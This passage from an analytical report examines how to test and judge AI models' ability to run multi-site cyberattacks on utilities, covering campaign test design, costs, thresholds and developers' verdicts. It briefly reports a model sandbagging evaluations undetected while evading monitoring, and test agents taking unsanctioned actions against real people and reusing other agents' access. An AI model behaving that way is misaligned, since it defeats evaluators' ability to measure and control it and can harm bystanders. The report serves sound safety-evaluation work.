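| 100 | 0.6 | 98% | 36% |
| 200 | 0.3 | 95% | 13% |

The warnings most hinder attackers who rely on having many targets. With 200 sites, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one makes the discovery (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so the extra targets the attack depends on also make it likely to be exposed. The halving is an invented figure, and a warning does not help a site whose staff ignore it. But a test in which victims cannot warn each other would miss the effect of warnings and could greatly overstate what a model can do.

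Dependence between sites can also help the attacker. If 100 utilities had identical systems, a method would work at all of them or at none. A 30 per cent chance at each site would then mean a 30 per cent chance for the whole attack, instead of the 2 in 100,000 expected if the sites were independent. An infected update from a shared supplier, as in SolarWinds, has a similar effect. Real utilities fall between identical and independent, and no published test of a model shows where in that range they fall.

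Speed may matter as much as persistence or coordination. Attackers who take six months to prepare, with a 1 per cent monthly chance of discovery at each of 50 sites, have only about a 5 per cent chance of staying unnoticed. If a model could do all the preparation in a day, the attackers could run thirty times the daily risk of discovery, or 1 per cent at each site, and still have a 61 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed (0.99⁵⁰).

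A one-day campaign may be realistic against office networks, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 hours. Learning 50 sets of industrial controls would presumably take longer. Public warnings are slow. Attackers were misusing ARTEX by August, but the FBI didn't issue its first alert about it until 13 November, at least ten weeks later. Security teams often share news privately much sooner, but a one-day campaign could be over before the news reached most of them. A poor stealth score is therefore reassuring only if the attack has to be slow.

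### What a campaign test would need

A proper test would give the model one objective that it can reach only through several organisations. Ten simulated utilities with different equipment and weaknesses would be a reasonable start, and a few could share a supplier, as real ones do. The model might have to interrupt service at five or more of them within the same half hour, which is roughly what the attackers achieved at three Ukrainian companies. Testers should choose the time of the attack and reveal it only after several weeks, so that the model has to maintain its access until then.

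Each utility needs its own team of defenders, who know nothing about the other utilities' networks but can warn the other teams. Testers should run the exercise with and without those warnings. The difference would show how much of the model's success depends on defenders not warning each other, and would help governments decide how much to spend on sharing alerts.

The test should also separate coordination from skill at intrusion. Testers can do this by first running the model against each network alone. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the networks are independent, it should compromise at least five of ten in about 83 per cent of campaigns. If it does so in only 40 per cent of campaigns, warnings, lost access or bad timing must account for the gap, and testers should be able to identify which from the records of each run.

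The main score should be how many utilities are out of service at the same time, and for how long. Testers should separately record how much service the defenders cut off themselves, how many hours of human help the attack needed, and how the number of sites the model held compared with the number given in its reports. Irregular suggests that developers also look at how an attack appears in their own usage records and which safeguards change the outcome. This is especially useful for campaigns, because a developer may see a pattern across 30 victims that no single victim can see.

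The agents would run for weeks, so the networks should have no open route to the internet, and someone should watch the test in real time. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August 2026 that agents in a cyber test had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, although AISI found no resulting harm. Some agents also used accounts and material that another agent had left behind, so testers should watch for copies cooperating without being asked to.

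### What it would cost

Computing power would account for little of the total cost. The Zero Energy runs cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running a model continuously on ten networks for eight weeks would cost roughly $150,000, and far less if the model spent most of that time waiting.

Human defenders cost much more than AI defenders. Having one person watch each network around the clock for eight weeks would take 13,440 hours, or about $1.3 million at an assumed $100 an hour. AI defenders could do it for perhaps $20,000 to $40,000, judging by the $1.31 to $2.81 that a central defender cost per one-hour session in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. It probably makes sense to use AI defenders in most runs and human teams in a few, to check that the AI defenders behave like human ones.

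Building the networks may be the largest obstacle. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months on Zero Energy, and at that pace ten networks would take the same team more than four years. Testers could instead vary a few basic designs, as long as the variations are large enough that one method doesn't work on every network.

Running ten eight-week campaigns one after another would also take about a year and a half. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the models' time horizons would double almost four times in that time. Running the campaigns simultaneously on copies of the networks avoids the delay. The total cost of computing and defence stays about the same, at ten times that of one campaign, but testers need ten times as many defenders at once. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is stable, which would save some of this money if the campaigns ran in batches.

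Testers could already run a cheaper test of persistence by giving a model a working foothold in one network, telling the defenders that an intruder is present somewhere, and measuring how long the model keeps its access. With AI defenders on both day and night shifts, testers could compress a month of password changes, updates and audits into a week. They would have to check the results against at least one real-time exercise, since human investigators don't work four or five times faster on a compressed schedule.

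## Judging whether a threshold has been reached

Nobody has published a test of a campaign against many utilities, so assessors have to judge a model's ability to disrupt infrastructure from tests of smaller tasks. How much they can conclude depends on whether the model passed or failed those tests, and on the kind of attacker the threshold covers.

### Why failures and successes count differently

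A campaign consists of intrusions, so a model that can't carry out single intrusions almost certainly can't run a campaign by itself. This inference holds only if *elicitation* was good, meaning that testers gave the model suitable tools, enough tokens and several attempts, and checked that it wasn't refusing. Success at single intrusions is weaker evidence that a model can run a campaign, because a campaign against infrastructure usually also requires knowledge of operational technology (OT), persistence and coordination.

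An invented example shows how a failure can be more informative than a pass. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model could run a campaign. Suppose also that 95 per cent of models with that ability would pass a test of single intrusions, as would 60 per cent of models without it. By Bayes' rule, a failure cuts the assessor's estimate to 1.4 per cent, while a pass raises it only to 15 per cent. If nearly every new model passes, a pass barely changes the estimate.

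Even a clear failure is weak evidence about whether the model could help experts. A state hacking unit that can already break into utilities might only want help understanding an unfamiliar control system, and a model that can't break into anything may explain it well. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder, and the point at which an attack becomes feasible to a gate. AI adds rungs, but a state starts with many more than a novice, so the same model can bring the state to the gate and leave the novice far below it. The gate's height represents how hard an outcome is to reach and doesn't measure its severity.

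A model that fails a test may still be able to carry out a campaign. The test may be harder than the real targets, or a low success rate may be enough because there are many targets. A model that could enter only 5 per cent of poorly protected organisations would still get into about 100 out of 2,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that low success rates are still profitable for a skilled criminal whose main constraint is labour, because each extra attempt costs little. This matters most for crimes where any victim will do, but it could also matter for a campaign against small water utilities with exposed controllers.

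A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sandbag in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes failure weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, though it doesn't show that the model sandbags unprompted. If 30 per cent of the campaign-capable models in the example failed because they refused or sandbagged, a failure would lower the assessor's estimate only from 10 to about 8 per cent.

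A single successful intrusion is sometimes enough to cause very large damage, as at Change Healthcare. It can also give attackers access to many targets that share a supplier, so an assessor who knows that 50 utilities depend on one company should treat a model's ability to enter that company as evidence about all 50.

### Bottleneck assessments and proxy tasks

The Frontier Model Forum recommends *bottleneck assessments*, which check whether a model performs a limiting step significantly better than other available resources. It lists five limiting steps: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining privileges inside a network, and attacking a hardened target autonomously.

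None of the five covers industrial controls, months of hidden access or many simultaneous targets. They suit the Forum's purpose, which is to show whether a model helps non-experts or can attack by itself. But a model could do well on all five and the results would still provide no evidence about coordination, the bottleneck GovAI found for a very large grid attack. The Forum also wants developers to base their decisions on cumulative evidence from several evaluations, and it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

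A *proxy task* is a task that testers can score and use in place of an ability they can't test directly. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They use capture-the-flag tasks as proxies. The developer has to show that the non-expert with the model still does worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", their term for someone one level up.

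They also require evidence, from experts or from experiments with people, that the proxy is a good one. Many arguments about infrastructure are weakest on this point. Capture-the-flag tasks are a plausible proxy for finding flaws in a utility's software, but a poor one for keeping its customers without power.

### Uplift trials

An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people. Testers usually give the model to a randomly chosen group of participants and ordinary resources, such as a search engine, to the rest, then compare the two groups' results.

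Two biology studies that CSIS describes show why the choice of task matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether people completed a multistage procedure. There could be a similar gap between planning an attack on a power station and carrying it out.

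Trials of very demanding attacks would be enormous. At the invented outcome threshold from earlier, a model raises ten criminals' chance of blacking out a million customers for a week from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. A trial would need about 100 teams with the model and 100 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is 2,000 people, and each team would need its own simulated grid to attack. Testing one step at a time would take far fewer people. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 per cent in novices' success at breaking into one company's network, for example, would take roughly 60 people in each group.

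### The safety case since 2024

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used them. Goemans and colleagues, from GovAI and the British institute, wrote their template to show how a developer could make one for cyber risk.

The template splits its main claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into claims about conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer picks the ways to cause harm that take the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't help with these probably can't help with anything harder. Proxy tasks and test results then support each claim. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and revise the case. The template also states *defeaters*, the ways each step could fail.

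This is an argument from inability, and it no longer works once a model passes the easy tasks. The developer then can't use the template to argue that the model couldn't black out a region, even though a pass doesn't show that it could. The leading models have reached that point. Goemans and colleagues would call OpenAI's case for releasing Astra a control argument, because it rested on safeguards.

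The template also assumes that individually acceptable risks remain acceptable together. That assumption is disputed for ordinary ransomware, where the concern is the yearly total.

Safety cases have since been used more visibly for *misalignment*, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its misalignment argument as eight numbered claims with sub-claims, including one that its threat modelling is sufficient. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it reviewed the claims and explained which ones the new evidence affected. Its cyber verdict on the same model takes a few paragraphs and has no such breakdown, so a weak step is much harder for a critic to find.

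Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical thresholds because they thought nobody could evaluate them reliably. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes the attempt anyway, for each type of attacker and attack:

added harm = q × N₀ × P × H

Here N₀ is the number of attacks without AI, q is the extra AI-enabled attacks as a fraction of that number, P is their success rate, and H is the harm from each success. With invented values of 100,000 attacks, a tenth more because of AI, a 5 per cent success rate and $1 million per success, the added harm is $500 million. If AI doubled the number of attacks instead, it would be $5 billion. The method compares the result with California's legal benchmark of $1 billion, so whether the added harm reaches the threshold in this example depends on q, which no capability test measures. The benchmark also applies to a single incident, whereas the formula adds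 up the harm from many.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one changes the estimates of others. They would help with infrastructure, where the chance of entering a utility may be related to the chance of disrupting it.

### How developers reached their recent verdicts

OpenAI designated Astra Critical after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The most important evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. The model escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI also cited benchmarks on exploiting software flaws. Its announcement doesn't describe any tests on industrial controls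 or tests of disruption, and its threshold doesn't require them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of cyber capability in the company's compliance framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still depends on people to complete large-scale operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because the company had not yet seen novel offensive capability, but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

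The card reports four capability tests, all on software flaws:

- On ExploitBench, the model built a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs.
- On flaws in an older version of Firefox, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, though without some of the browser's usual protections.
- On a test of open-source software, it reached the top score on 17 targets, against 13 for Mythos 5, but was no better at finding flaws.
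- On ExploitGym, it improved on Mythos 5.

None of these tests involves a large-scale operation or measures persistence, although the tier definitions include both. The verdict may well be right, but "we have yet to see it" is weak evidence because Anthropic's published tests didn't cover part of what it would need to see.

Anthropic added extra safeguards anyway, which suggests that it doesn't consider the exact threshold very important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's threshold verdicts are based on "vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good. In discussing biology, he demanded that the company say what higher number would have changed its mind, and that demand applies equally to the cyber tiers.

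With its separate alert threshold, Google DeepMind can also reach a middle verdict, though outsiders can't check it against a size of harm.

Evidence about industrial systems is occasionally published. According to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview, outside testers found that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself but could not solve an operational technology (OT) range. The Decoder reported that a newer version completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, the following month, so a judgment that the model posed no danger to industrial systems would soon have been out of date.

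### A worked verdict

Kestrel, an invented model, passed every run on a well-secured company network where nobody responded to the attack. It completed 3 of 10 runs on an undefended industrial range. Against active defenders on company networks, it succeeded in 12 of 40 runs, or 30 per cent. Nobody tested it on several targets at once.

Kestrel has reached the first threshold, which is the ability to carry out a complete attack on one reasonably well-protected company. Defenders stopped the model in 70 per cent of runs, but an attacker who used it against five similar companies would have an 83 per cent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). Kestrel would not meet a threshold of 50 per cent reliability against defenders, because the plausible range for its success rate, based on 40 runs, is about 17 to 47 per cent.

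The second threshold, which is invented, is reached when the chance that ten criminals with no OT experience could cause the week-long blackout rises to at least 10 per cent. Multiplying the 30 per cent for getting past defenders by the 30 per cent for the industrial range is not a reliable way to estimate that chance, though it gives 9 per cent, just under the threshold.

The 9 per cent figure means very little. An industrial range may include office-network steps, so the calculation could count entry twice. Nobody defended the range used in this test. If both estimates are off in the same direction, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 1 to 31 per cent. The figure is also for one site, so it might be roughly right for starting an outage if one large utility served all million customers. But the Ukrainian distributors averaged only 75,000 affected customers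 each, and at that size the attackers would need to succeed at 14 companies. If they tried 50, with a 9 per cent chance at each, they would have about 1 chance in 10,000 of succeeding at 14 or more. No test measured whether the power would stay off for a week, and no novices took part.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether Kestrel has reached the second threshold, so the verdict depends on the burden of proof. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule a capability out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, would add them for Kestrel, but one that waits for positive evidence would not.

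The third threshold is a grid attack causing $100 billion of damage. If attackers have a 30 per cent chance of breaking into each of 100 independent sites, their chance of breaking into at least 50 is about 2 in 100,000, and they would still have to manipulate the controls. This is some evidence that Kestrel could not carry out such an attack alone. It is little evidence that a mid-sized state with engineers but too few hackers could not do so with Kestrel's help, since Kestrel might do the hacking. If the threshold covered any attack causing $100 billion of damage, the assessor would also have to consider worms, and none of Kestrel's tests measured the rare exploits that worms require.

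| Threshold | Shown | Not shown | Untested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One well-protected company | Complete attacks, sometimes against defenders | Reliable success against defenders | Companies very different from the ranges | Reached |
| A million customers for a week, by low-skilled criminals | Some complete attacks on one undefended control system | Success at a defended plant | Help to novices, several sites, a lasting outage | Undetermined |
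| $100 billion grid attack | Some of the component skills | A high enough success rate per site | Coordination, persistence, interference with recovery, help to states | No evidence that it is reached; help to a mid-sized state remains open |

### What scale of harm should trigger safeguards?

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around that scenario. A model that could help low-skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains, which should already have forced the developer to act. The effect of a lower barrier on top-tier states is unclear because fear of retaliation already restrains them. The argument leaves out groups between these two extremes, and a model could matter a great deal to them. It shows that a $100 billion trigger would rarely be the first one reached, but the capability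 could still be harmful.

The arithmetic of multi-site attacks supports GovAI's preference for a $10 billion threshold. Suppose an attacker had a 30 per cent chance of success at each of 100 sites. If the smaller attack needed 20 sites instead of 50, its chance of success would rise from 2 in 100,000 to about 99 per cent, assuming the sites are independent and no warnings pass between them. A smaller attack also contributes more expected harm than one ten times its size if it is more than ten times as likely. But a laboratory can't stage a $10 billion attack either, so assessors would still depend on proxies. GovAI keeps the larger scenario to help understand the risks below it.

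Others would act much earlier, when a model becomes good at single intrusions. One reason is that defenders need time to fix their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites a survey of 150 operational technology (OT) organisations in which only 15 per cent applied software fixes monthly or more often. Nearly half cited a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared downtime. If downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, restricting a closed model gives a utility that patches quarterly time for one or two rounds of fixes. S&P Global reports that an American executive order of 2 June set up a channel through which infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies can get flaws fixed before attackers use them.

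Defenders may waste the time that early safeguards give them. Patching also doesn't fix default passwords or controllers connected directly to the internet. These are good reasons to pair early safeguards with help for small utilities, but weak reasons to give attackers the model sooner.

Tests of intrusion also cost far less than a campaign test with human defenders. Critics can fairly object that low cost doesn't justify testing the wrong ability, and that models are reaching the top scores on many of these tests. Still, a developer needs some answer before each release, and a campaign test could take longer than the time between releases.

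The third reason is cumulative harm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing it. It cites Costa Rica, whose government declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware campaign. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that attacks involving AI already cost far more than the study's "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. The participant's estimate is unsupported, and some attacks involving AI might have succeeded without it. Even if society can adapt to losses that build up gradually, people still bear them in the meantime.

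The main case against early safeguards is that they hinder defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Most users aren't doing security work, so the rate could be much higher for those who are. If only 5 per cent of sessions touched on a restricted subject, for example, the safeguards could be interrupting nearly all of them. OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate defensive work at launch.

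Developers respond by giving vetted defenders fuller access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms, with strong safeguards for the public and fewer for approved organisations. Anthropic also let the public version of its September model look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, while blocking the same work on compiled programs, which attackers more often face. These measures help large security teams most, since a rural water utility is much less likely to apply for special access.

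Opponents also complain that warnings about intrusion skill have no fixed connection to severe harm. If every leading model is rated "Critical" and no regional blackout follows, officials may stop listening. The absence of a disaster doesn't prove the warnings false, because the safeguards may have helped prevent one. But the complaint is justified when a developer rates a model on its skill at finding flaws and lets readers assume that it tested the model's ability to carry out an infrastructure-scale campaign.

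The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because GovAI objects to burdensome safeguards built for one scenario. If a model shows skill at intrusion, its developer can respond with monitoring and vetted access, which it can later relax. Evidence of skill in OT, persistence or coordination could then trigger more burdensome measures, such as delaying a release until utilities have had time to prepare. This would also follow CSIS's advice to aim safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening.

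### Common errors

Readers can spot many faulty verdicts without access to the model.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating a score as a quantity of harm | A benchmark result appears beside a damage figure, with no account of the attack that connects them |
| Reading failure at the first step as inability at later ones | A range has one overall score, and the model never reached the industrial part |
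| Counting refusals or sandbagging as inability | The report gives no refusal rate, or scores jump when testers switch the safeguards off |
| Treating "untested" as "unable" | The words "no evidence" refer to an ability that no test measured |
| Mistaking possibility for reliability | The report lists objectives met but not the number of attempts |
| Confusing autonomous skill with uplift | The verdict concerns novices, but no people took part in the tests |
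| Letting one site stand for many | Someone multiplies one network's success rate across a whole grid, ignoring warnings and shared equipment |
| Choosing the pass mark afterwards | Each new model is "closer" to the threshold, and nobody has said what score would cross it |
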